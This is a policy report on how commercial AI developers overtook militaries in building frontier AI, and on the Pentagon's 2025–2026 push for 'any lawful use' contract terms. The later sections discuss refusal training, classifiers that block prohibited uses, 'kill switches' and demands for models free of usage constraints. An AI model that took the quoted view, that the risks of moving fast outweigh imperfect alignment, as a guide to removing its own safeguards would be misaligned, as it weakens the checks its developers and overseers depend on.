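# Who leads AI development, companies or militaries, and what this means for the ties between them

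## What civil–military integration is, and how AI passed from military funding to companies

Companies that sell mainly to civilians build the most capable AI systems, and armed forces mostly get these systems by buying them. This position is unfamiliar to a defence ministry, because it did not commission the product, it is one buyer among many, and the developers may have views about what the product should be used for. Governments, developers and their critics disagree about how closely companies and armed forces should work together, and much of this disagreement is older than AI.

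This report is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People can use these models for many tasks they weren't specifically built for. The same OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, for example, can summarise a report on sales or on troop movements. OpenAI is a commercial developer, a company that builds AI mainly for paying consumers and businesses, whereas a defence contractor's main customer is the military. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts AI with other military technologies. National security needs drove those technologies and federal money paid for them, while commercial industry funds most AI and advances it for civilian purposes. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) therefore has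 to attract suppliers that could do without its business.

### Dual-use technology, spin-off and spin-on

A technology is dual-use if it has both military and civilian uses. *Beyond Spinoff* (Branscomb, Carter and colleagues, 1992) defines the term in almost those words. *Dual Use Technology* (Bailey, 1993), a study for the National Defense University, quotes a wider definition that Congress put into law in 1992, under which services, standards and purchasing practices can also be dual-use. Export officials use the term for goods that need an export licence because a foreign army might want them.

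Such technology can pass in either direction. In a spin-off, it passes from military to civilian use. For example, the Pentagon developed the satellite navigation system GPS for its own forces, and drivers now use it to navigate. In a spin-on, it passes from civilian to military use. The usual example is commercial chips, which by the early 1990s had improved so much that they could often replace chips built to military specifications, according to *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

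GPS began as a military technology, but in the 1991 Gulf War the United States and its allies used commercial GPS receivers alongside more accurate military ones. Navigation data from the commercial receivers played a decisive part in the allied victory, and Iraq could have used the same receivers. The Office of Technology Assessment counted this among the dangers of relying on commercial goods. The same concern applies to any AI model on general sale.

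American policymakers long took "spin-off" for granted, expecting that the Pentagon would pay for risky research and companies would find products in the results without further help. Computers partly fit this pattern, since federal money paid for most of the country's early digital machines, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). But Bailey, an Air Force colonel, judged the idea flawed because little technology had moved unless people worked to transfer it. Patent rules were one obstacle. Until 1980 the government owned the inventions it funded and would license them to anybody, so no company could get an exclusive right. Some inventions went unused because no company would pay to develop a product that its rivals could copy. "Dual-use" was a better term than "spin-off" in one respect, since it didn't assume whether the military or companies would go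 first.

### Four things that integration can mean

Civil–military integration is the degree to which a country's military and civilian economy share technology, firms, people and facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment found no single definition and broadly defined it as the merging of the defence industry and the larger commercial industry into one national base, which would serve both kinds of customer with common technologies, workers, equipment and sites. It thought that a complete merger would probably exist only in theory. The defence market will always be somewhat separate because it has one dominant buyer, which has its own needs and must account for public money. A firm can also integrate only some of its activities, for example by using one laboratory for both military and commercial work but manufacturing in separate plants.

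People who argue about integration often have different arrangements in mind, and at least four are worth separating.

The simplest form of civil–military integration is for the military to buy finished products from companies. In 1994 the standard example was a personal computer, with the same model used at the Pentagon and at General Motors. Today it might be a subscription to an AI model. The military gets roughly what the company's other customers get, on terms it negotiates with the company.

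Joint development gives the military influence over what gets made. In SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium that Bailey describes, the federal government contributed $100 million and 14 companies together matched that amount to improve American chip manufacturing.

Integration can also mean sharing people and facilities, such as a production line that makes both civilian and military goods, or a commercial workshop that overhauls military jet engines. For AI, the nearest equivalents are engineers who move between a company and a ministry, and data centres that run both civilian and military work.

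Civil–military integration differs from state command, in which the government gives firms orders. In the Second World War, for example, the US government halted the production of civilian cars and had the factories make tanks and aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment left state command out of its definition of integration. It expected the managers of a merged industry to decide on technical, legal and economic grounds, as commercial firms do. The difference is large for an AI developer, because a company under orders loses the seller's freedom to refuse a sale or attach conditions to it.

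Two other terms sound similar. Civilian control of the armed forces means that elected politicians, not generals, decide on war and military policy. It has no fixed relation to industry. During the Cold War, the United States had firm civilian control and a defence industry that was largely cut off from the rest of the economy. Military–civil fusion is the Chinese Communist Party's version of civil–military integration. CSIS's *China’s Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* traces how the phrase replaced "civil-military integration" in official Chinese plans under Xi Jinping. By 2026, according to *The Staged Death of China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, Beijing had stopped using the phrase but kept the policy.

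### Why the United States had two industries

The American separation grew out of how the Pentagon bought things. It required cost accounts that no commercial customer asked for, so firms put their defence work in separate divisions to keep the overheads off their other business. It also wrote its own specifications, ordered in small and irregular quantities, classified some of the technology and valued performance over price. This could be expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a secure telephone whose military version cost ten times as much as a commercial one, although the commercial model came out some months later, with better and cheaper parts.

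The Office of Technology Assessment gave less weight to saving money as an argument for integration than to gaining access to technology that was advancing faster in the commercial sector. Individual case studies had implied savings of 20 to 60 per cent, but the Office expected far less across the defence industry as a whole. Its illustrative figure was 2 to 3 per cent, which would still have saved several billion dollars a year.

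The 1994 study also listed features that make a product easy for soldiers and civilians to share: both need it for similar purposes, it is a service, and commercial technology is ahead of military technology. General-purpose AI has all of these features, so by the study's criteria it is close to an ideal candidate, at least until someone builds it into a weapon. The study also warned that a commercial supplier might fail the military in wartime because of strikes, bankruptcy, or "a different political view of the ongoing conflict". This was a passing remark about maintenance and other services, but it is much more central to the argument about AI.

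### How military money built the field

AI began as a civilian project. The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name, and companies paid for the researchers they sent. Two of the workshop's four organisers came from industry: Claude Shannon from Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester from IBM.

Military money arrived at almost the same time, as the National Research Council shows. The Air Force, through the research institute RAND, paid for most of the work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. Meanwhile, IBM's interest declined, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

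The scale of military funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for information processing. From then until the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI research. It concentrated the money on a few universities, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon, and at first it asked for little in return. One computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the DARPA office, justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, but researchers could work largely without regard to military applications.

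That freedom shrank after 1969. During the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" utility to specific military functions, and DARPA's managers had to justify AI by its usefulness to the armed forces. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion planned over ten years. The program aimed to build an assistant for Air Force pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a system for managing air battles for the Navy. About 60 per cent of the money was for industry, and more than 20 of the 30 prime contractors in software and AI were established defence contractors.

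Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Tables reprinted by the National Research Council imply that the Pentagon supplied about five-sixths of the money in both years. The tables do not include companies' own spending.

The history of speech recognition better shows how military and private money mixed. DARPA committed $3 million a year to it from 1971, then dropped the programme after five years amid a dispute over whether the results had met the goals. IBM continued its own work. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech recognition as students at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM, grew frustrated with its reluctance to sell simpler products, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Custom projects, government contracts and early products supported the company until 1997, when it released a program that could take dictation at a natural pace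 on an ordinary computer. This was a spin-off, but it took 26 years and private investment as well as DARPA's, which tends to support Bailey's doubts that technology transfers by itself.

### How the lead passed to companies

Commercial AI was growing well before the recent boom. The United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996. Private firms held the vast majority, led by IBM and Hitachi. Changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain some of the rise. From 1991 to 1996, DARPA's annual budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million.

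The Clinton administration tried to integrate commercial and military technology development through its Technology Reinvestment Project, which paid for commercial technologies that the military would need. Dragon Systems was among the firms that won an award. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that political pressure made it hard to stop defence needs from crowding out commercial ones.

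Defence money could still start something new. In 2004 DARPA, with military requirements in mind, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross the desert from California to Nevada, but no team finished. A year later five teams completed the course and Stanford's won a $2 million prize, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology* quotes the view that such technology "almost instantly finds civilian applications". That may be true once the technology works, but DARPA had set out to build the Army a driverless vehicle more than twenty years earlier.

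Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, became the leading method in the 2010s. Companies had an advantage because they had the most data, computing power and skilled people. Their services collected data from users, and their revenue paid for chips and salaries. Eastwood reports in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, that about 70 per cent of people with a PhD in AI now take jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Eastwood also reports that Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, as much as all US agencies outside the Pentagon gave universities for AI research in 2021. Academic laboratories could no longer afford the computing on their own, as *Who is leading in AI* (2023) also notes. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to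 96 per cent in 2021.

These comparisons cover companies and universities, not militaries, but they matter here because universities had been one of the Pentagon's main routes into AI research since the 1960s. When universities fell behind, that route no longer led to the most capable systems. The Pentagon kept using it, though. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines the Pentagon's calls for academic research proposals from 2007 to 2023, the period in which companies pulled ahead.

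In April 2015 Ashton Carter, who had co-written *Beyond Spinoff* and was by then defence secretary, gave a lecture at Stanford. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, he wanted the Pentagon to partner with businesses and use commercially driven technology. He argued that the bridge between Washington and Silicon Valley needed rebuilding, in the account published by CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, *Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter unveils cyber strategy*. Many of the old obstacles remained years later. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law and buying practices.

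### Four views of how close the two should be

Even when a company is willing to sell AI to a military that wants to buy it, the two can disagree about how the military may use it and whether the arrangement is good at all. Some people think militaries should have commercial AI for every lawful use, because governments, not suppliers, are responsible for a country's defence. Others think a developer may set limits on military use of its systems and refuse to sell without them. Some want the state to build or own its most capable AI, so that national security does not depend on private companies. Others want military and civilian AI to be more separate than they are now, because they think close ties endanger civilians, companies or peace between states.

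## How far companies lead in AI, and where militaries still do

The argument that companies lead in AI and militaries follow is that companies hold most of each resource needed to build frontier AI, namely compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs models), skilled people, data, and the revenue or investment to pay for the rest. So companies decide what the best systems can do and when they come out, and armed forces adapt what companies have made. The evidence that companies hold most of these resources is strong for compute and money, and weaker for data. The conclusion that companies lead and militaries adapt holds well for general-purpose models, but badly for the weapons and sensors that a military might connect to them.

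### Counting models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, covers 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies built 87. Companies and universities built five together, a university built one, and the other two came from elsewhere. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. None of the 20 organisations the survey charts for that year is a defence ministry, armed service, military laboratory or defence research agency.

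Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, pick the models on this list by hand. They include a model if it advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list doesn't include every model. The list also favours organisations that publicise their work. Companies announce models to win customers, but a military laboratory may have good reasons to keep its models secret, and nobody can cite a secret model. A program that identifies ships from radar returns might be the best in the world at its task and never appear on the list.

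Public counts can't rule out that a defence body has built a frontier model in secret, but the physical requirements make it unlikely. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to company figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A secret rival to OpenAI would need a comparable supply of power and chips, and somebody at a chip supplier or an electricity company would probably notice.

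The Pentagon's own account of its hardware doesn't suggest a hidden lead either. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the department's clusters of AI chips as "fragmented, disconnected" and criticises buying them ad hoc. The department had an incentive to emphasise these problems, since it was asking for $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

Classified versions of commercial models are much easier to hide. A military could take a company's model, train it further on secret data and run it on a secret network, and the resulting model would not appear on public lists. It might beat the public version at military tasks, but most of its abilities would still come from the company's original training.

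### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

Companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Government and academic laboratories had run many of the leading early machines, such as the American supercomputer Summit. The public sector's total capacity still grew 1.8-fold a year, but companies' capacity grew 2.7-fold.

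The underlying dataset draws on news reports, company announcements and other public sources, and some entries are rough estimates from a site's power supply. A classified machine would be missing unless someone had reported it. The public sector also includes universities and civilian laboratories, so the military's share of the counted capacity must be smaller than the 20 per cent that companies don't have, though the figures don't show by how much.

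Another Epoch AI dataset tracks chips instead of buildings. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI counted, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the main manufacturers have sold and converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. It then divides the total among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

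Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the gaps in this method. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. A significant minority of the compute belongs to "Other" customers, a category that would presumably include a defence ministry's own chips. If the Pentagon rents capacity from Amazon, the chips count as Amazon's.

Most of this compute doesn't go into frontier AI. Google and Meta use much of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents out a large part to other companies. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used and rented most of it from cloud companies.

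A developer evidently doesn't have to own its compute to reach the frontier, so a shortage of military-owned chips alone can't explain why militaries buy AI instead of building it. In principle, a defence ministry could rent from the same cloud companies as OpenAI. That would be very expensive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even with its own model, the ministry would still depend on companies for the machines.

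### People and data

Skilled people are harder to count than chips, but 70 per cent of AI PhDs take jobs in industry, which is one sign that the skills are concentrated there. Pay is an obvious reason. Epoch AI recounts that when Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Government recruiters have trouble matching industry pay.

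American companies have also been able to hire from abroad, while classified work in the United States generally requires citizenship. That advantage is shrinking. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, with most of the latest drop coming in a single year. Fewer arrivals will hurt companies first, but will also hurt the Pentagon because it buys from them.

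The claim that companies hold most of the data needs more qualification. Frontier models learn first from text on the public web, which a defence ministry could collect too. Some leading researchers think developers have already used up the best of it, while one set of projections that Stanford HAI cites puts that point between 2026 and 2032. Developers would then gain more from private data and from carefully preparing the data they have. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developers achieved this by pruning their training data, removing duplicates and selecting from what remained.

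Companies have plenty of private data about how people write, program and search, but very little about what a submarine sounds like or how a missile appears on radar. Their lead in data therefore holds for general-purpose models but not for many military tasks.

### Comparing the money

In October 2026 four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments that year, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their guidance to investors: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta.

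For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million a year earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The four companies' plans are about 13 times as large, but the two sums would buy very different things, and the Pentagon had not yet received the money.

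The group is the successor to Replicator, a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of cheap drones. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called it "a pathfinder" that looks for the best technology, tests companies' systems and gives them feedback. By that account, the group buys and integrates technology, while companies still do most of the inventing. Hurst also said the $70 billion in the Pentagon's wider plan for drones and counter-drone weapons would all go into existing systems and technologies, as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

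Little of the request resembles spending on frontier AI, judging by a breakdown of $53.6 billion of it. The Department of War wanted $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Another $4.3 billion was for training, personnel and related support. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent, was for the software, controls and interfaces that let autonomous machines work together.

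The companies' figure isn't all AI either. Amazon's part includes spending on its retail business, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $46 billion AI infrastructure request is more similar to what the companies are buying, and it is about one-sixteenth of their figure.

The Pentagon's total request for 2027 was about $1.45 trillion, roughly twice what the four companies planned to invest. The draft bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide $203 billion for research, development and testing, about as much as Alphabet's capital budget. But it would also provide $203 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, $42 billion for ships and $47 billion for additional munitions. A defence ministry has to pay for all of these before it can try to match a cloud company's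 spending on data centres.

### What Congress has approved

Only $1 billion of the autonomous warfare request was in the ordinary budget. The rest depended on a separate bill that Congress would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. Hurst defended this choice, saying that the Pentagon has more time to spend reconciliation money and that it suits one-off increases and fast-changing technologies.

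The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, arguing that manufacturers invest in research and production when they can rely on steady annual funding, which a single infusion of cash doesn't provide. It added that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from that law. The committee's objection covered core defence programmes in general, but it seems particularly strong for drones if the Pentagon wants small new manufacturers to build factories.

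Congressional committees have proposed far less than the Pentagon wanted. The House Appropriations Committee's bill has $1 billion for the group, according to the committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. Members approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 in June 2026, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate committee's draft spreads an additional $3 billion across the armed services.

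In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio points out in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) that it isn't clear this was the same money. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026). Congress had not yet settled its ordinary appropriations for 2027 either, so neither committee's figure was law.

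If the House's $1 billion prevails, the four companies' investment will be more than 700 times the group's budget instead of 13 times. A ratio that can change this much is a poor measure of who leads in AI. The episode is better evidence that companies can commit money faster. Amazon raised its 2026 plan by $20 billion between January and July without needing a vote in Congress.

Still, the companies can't keep spending at this rate unless it brings results. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital investment, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70 per cent from a year earlier. Fitzgerald reports that it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that rapid growth in AI investment will continue after 2026. If it stopped, companies would keep the chips they had already bought, so their lead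 in compute would outlast the boom by some years.

### Who pays the developers

Frontier AI developers vary in how much of their revenue comes from consumers, although people often describe them as consumer companies. ChatGPT made frontier AI a consumer product, and in October 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that paying consumers provided about 75 per cent of the company's revenue. Anthropic got about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses in 2025. Google and Meta have billions of consumers as users but earn most of their money from advertisers.

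Business demand has since grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI found that demand for frontier models had grown especially fast in programming and agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Consumers buy some of this, but employers pay for much of it. "Commercial developer" is a safer name because it doesn't imply that a company sells chatbots to the public and only reluctantly deals with institutions.

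The Pentagon is a small customer by comparison. Its 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million in one year, that would have been less than 1 per cent of its annualised revenue in spring 2026. At the rate it was growing, Anthropic could have replaced that revenue within days, whereas a defence contractor can rarely afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

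The Pentagon didn't necessarily depend on Anthropic. It had alternatives because it signed with four developers, although changing models takes work once people have built software around one. A government can also hurt a company in ways unrelated to the size of a contract, for example by discouraging its other customers. Revenue shares show only that the Pentagon can't get much influence over these developers by spending at its 2025 rate.

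### What commercial demand favours

If governments provide so little of the revenue, other customers will have more influence over what developers build. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease for CNAS, a Washington think tank, considers what this means for national security and contrasts AI with nuclear energy. Academics had the early ideas about nuclear energy, the US government built the bomb, and companies began to run power stations after a 1954 law set the terms. With AI, companies are leading development while people are still discovering what the technology can do and how it might go wrong.

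Companies direct their research towards products they expect to sell, and they choose which customers to serve first. The relative size of the markets will therefore affect which capabilities appear and who gets them. CNAS distinguishes between sales to businesses, consumers and governments, and a developer's use of its own AI to earn money indirectly. It expects businesses and governments to be more cautious than consumers, and so to demand more safety and security. Consumers may demand less because they know too little about the risks, or because some of the harm falls on other people. When a developer uses AI internally, outsiders may not learn about the risks at all.

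This argument is plausible, but CNAS supports it with interviews and scenarios, and makes no causal claim that one market structure is better than another. Commercial demand can also produce military capabilities by accident. Businesses pay for models that are good at programming, and that skill also helps a model find weaknesses in software. CNAS mentions Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws, so the company withheld it from public release. Intelligence agencies and armed forces want such flaws for espionage and defence, and they didn't have to create a separate market to get a model that can find them.

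The paper recommends that governments use their purchases to reward safe and secure AI. Based on the figures above, the Pentagon's purchases would give a large developer only a weak incentive. They would have more effect if other cautious buyers, such as banks and hospitals, adopted the same requirements.

### Where militaries still lead

Commercial incentives also help explain where militaries are ahead. Companies have little reason to develop a capability on their own if armed forces are its only large customer or its only lawful users. Defence contractors do much of the engineering in these fields, but the military sets the requirements, pays for the work and controls access to the results.

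Weapons integration is one area where militaries still lead. Before an aircraft can carry a new missile, engineers have to show that the missile separates safely, that the aircraft's computers can communicate with it and that the pilot can aim it. The Department of War requested $101 million for 2027 towards integrating one new air-to-air missile with the F-35 fighter, and $74 million towards a pylon and an anti-ship missile for the same aircraft. An AI developer might improve the software that recognises a target, but it can't do the rest without the aircraft, the missile and permission to use both.

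Militaries also have sensors that no civilian would buy. The same budget request includes $7.7 billion for satellites whose radar tracks aircraft in flight, and $217 million to build a radar that detects objects beyond the horizon. Companies do sell satellite images and communications to civilians, so the division between military and commercial technology isn't fixed. The Pentagon set aside $800 million to bring more suppliers into a military satellite network as commercial technology matures.

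Companies lack the data that militaries record with such sensors and in actual fighting. In Project Maven, which began in 2017, the Pentagon had far more drone footage than its analysts could watch. It needed outside skills to make use of the footage, so it turned to Google and other companies for software that could recognise objects in it. Combat data can go out of date when an enemy changes its equipment or tactics, and old recordings may be useless for training a model if nobody has labelled them.

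Electronic warfare means disrupting or exploiting an enemy's radio and radar signals while protecting one's own. Companies lack customers in this field, and US law also generally forbids private parties to operate jammers. A company can simulate jamming on a computer, but to test its drone against real jamming, it usually needs a government's permission and a place where the interference won't affect aircraft or telephones.

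Armed forces control most of the places where military AI can be tested in the field. In 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force flew a modified F-16 under AI control against an F-16 with a human pilot, over Edwards Air Force Base in California. Safety pilots sat in the AI-controlled aircraft in case they had to take over. Companies helped write the software, but none could have arranged the test alone.

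Cheap drones are closer to the boundary between what companies lead and what militaries lead. The US Army said in December 2025 that $1 billion would buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or under $3,000 each. Oliverio reports that Hegseth wants to make it easier for new companies to compete for this business. The military has no great technical lead in aircraft this cheap. Its advantage is that soldiers can try thousands of them in realistic conditions and tell the manufacturers what broke. The $4.5 billion request for software that coordinates autonomous machines follows the same approach, since developers would test the software on real systems and revise it as operators reported problems.

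## The view that militaries should have commercial AI for any lawful use

Companies that sell frontier AI usually restrict how customers may use it. The Trump administration thinks the law should be the only limit on military use. In the most defensible form of this view, a developer may refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but one that does sell should have no more say over military operations than a truck manufacturer has.

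### The case for it

The main argument is that elected governments should decide how a country uses force. American voters choose the president and Congress, and military officers answer to civilian leaders whom voters can replace, but nobody votes for the head of an AI company. Trump's June 2026 directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, attributes the public's trust in the armed forces to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. A company that could forbid a lawful operation would interfere with that chain without answering to anyone in it.

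Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, compares AI to an aircraft. In an interview reprinted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), he recalls telling Anthropic's staff, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." The comparison is fair in that Boeing doesn't choose the Air Force's targets. But Boeing hands over the plane, whereas an AI developer often keeps running the model in the cloud and so takes part in every use of it. Michael's side would answer that this continuing involvement is why the supplier's power needs limits.

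Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to companies making decisions in war that "are ultimately state obligations", including decisions about the guardrails on a state's military use of AI.

Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Michael gives the example of having two minutes to shoot down a Chinese hypersonic missile. He says Anthropic's staff told him he could call them and they would work something out, though he acknowledges that they deny this. Two minutes is too little time to negotiate an exception to a contract. But a language model in a distant data centre would be a strange choice for aiming an interceptor, and the concern seems more realistic for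 slower work. A headquarters might spend months building its planning around one model and then lose access to it during a campaign.

CDR Salamander, a retired officer who served at the NATO-led headquarters in Kabul, compares companies' limits on military AI to "national caveats", the limits allied governments put on troops they sent to Afghanistan. He describes planning for a district where only 100 of the 2,500 allied troops could go on combat missions. His example shows how much trouble restrictions can cause a planner. But elected governments imposed the caveats, so the comparison doesn't help the argument from democracy.

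NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, separates this demand from the question of what the military may lawfully do with the system. A company could promise never to switch off a model in use and still prohibit domestic surveillance in its contract. The need for reliable tools is therefore a stronger argument for banning "kill switches" than for allowing any lawful use. Supporters of any lawful use can reply that a developer has few ways to enforce a limit except refusing or withdrawing service, which is what commanders worry about.

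Supporters also argue that rivals won't wait. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer, who answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is a good reason to adopt AI quickly if a rival is doing the same, but a weaker reason to remove every restriction, because some restrictions would help a rival more than others. A ban on autonomous weapons might put American forces at a disadvantage against China's, but it's hard to see how a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would.

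The last argument follows from companies' lead in general-purpose AI. If the best models are commercial and improve every few months, a military that takes years to approve software will always be using old models. Each restriction that officials have to negotiate adds to the delay. NSPM-11 directs agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff.

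### The July 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, as part of a "commercial-first approach". The developers would help build agentic systems for the Pentagon's work and in return learn more about what the military needed.

Details of the contracts came out only after a public records lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats, and they would brief it on how their models performed and what might come next. They would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy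 and join exercises simulating real situations. Google would also brief it on how America's adversaries used AI.

This is closer to joint development than to buying a finished product. It should help the Pentagon get AI that suits its work, but it weakens the comparison with trucks and aircraft, since the Pentagon was asking these suppliers for advice on strategy. It also asked them to forecast the risks of their future models. Khlaaf considers that a conflict of interest and prefers independent assessments.

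### The order of January 2026

The July contracts didn't settle what the military could use the models for. Hegseth, the defence secretary, addressed this on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race driven by commercial innovation and told the department to become an "AI-first" force. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.

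Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects". Each would have a single leader, report progress monthly and give a first demonstration within six months.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies find and test new ways to fight with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents support decisions, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
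| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better and faster simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give leading models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Work out how to build and deploy agents for administrative work |

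The projects differ greatly in how likely they are to conflict with developers' usage policies. Using an agent to fill in forms is unlikely to violate any developer's policy, while using one to help select and strike targets could violate several.

In the document, Hegseth required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system does what people intend.

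### What an any-lawful-use term changes

A commercial AI contract normally includes the developer's usage policy, so a customer who uses the model for a task the policy bans breaks the contract, even if the task is legal. Under an any-lawful-use term, the developer's own rules no longer apply, and a developer that objects to a military use has to argue that it is illegal.

Hegseth's order didn't include the standard wording, and the Pentagon still hadn't released the wording when LexBlog published a legal commentary on the strategy. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, suggests how such a term might work. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would override any conflicting commercial terms. Crowell & Moring's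 *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that a new version in June pulled back from this broad licence. So officials within the same administration haven't insisted on such terms for every purchase.

Permission to use a model for a task doesn't guarantee that the model will do it. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that can detect and block prohibited uses. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, asks whether the permission or the safeguards should prevail if the safeguards block a lawful use. She reads Hegseth's demand for models "free from usage policy constraints" as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

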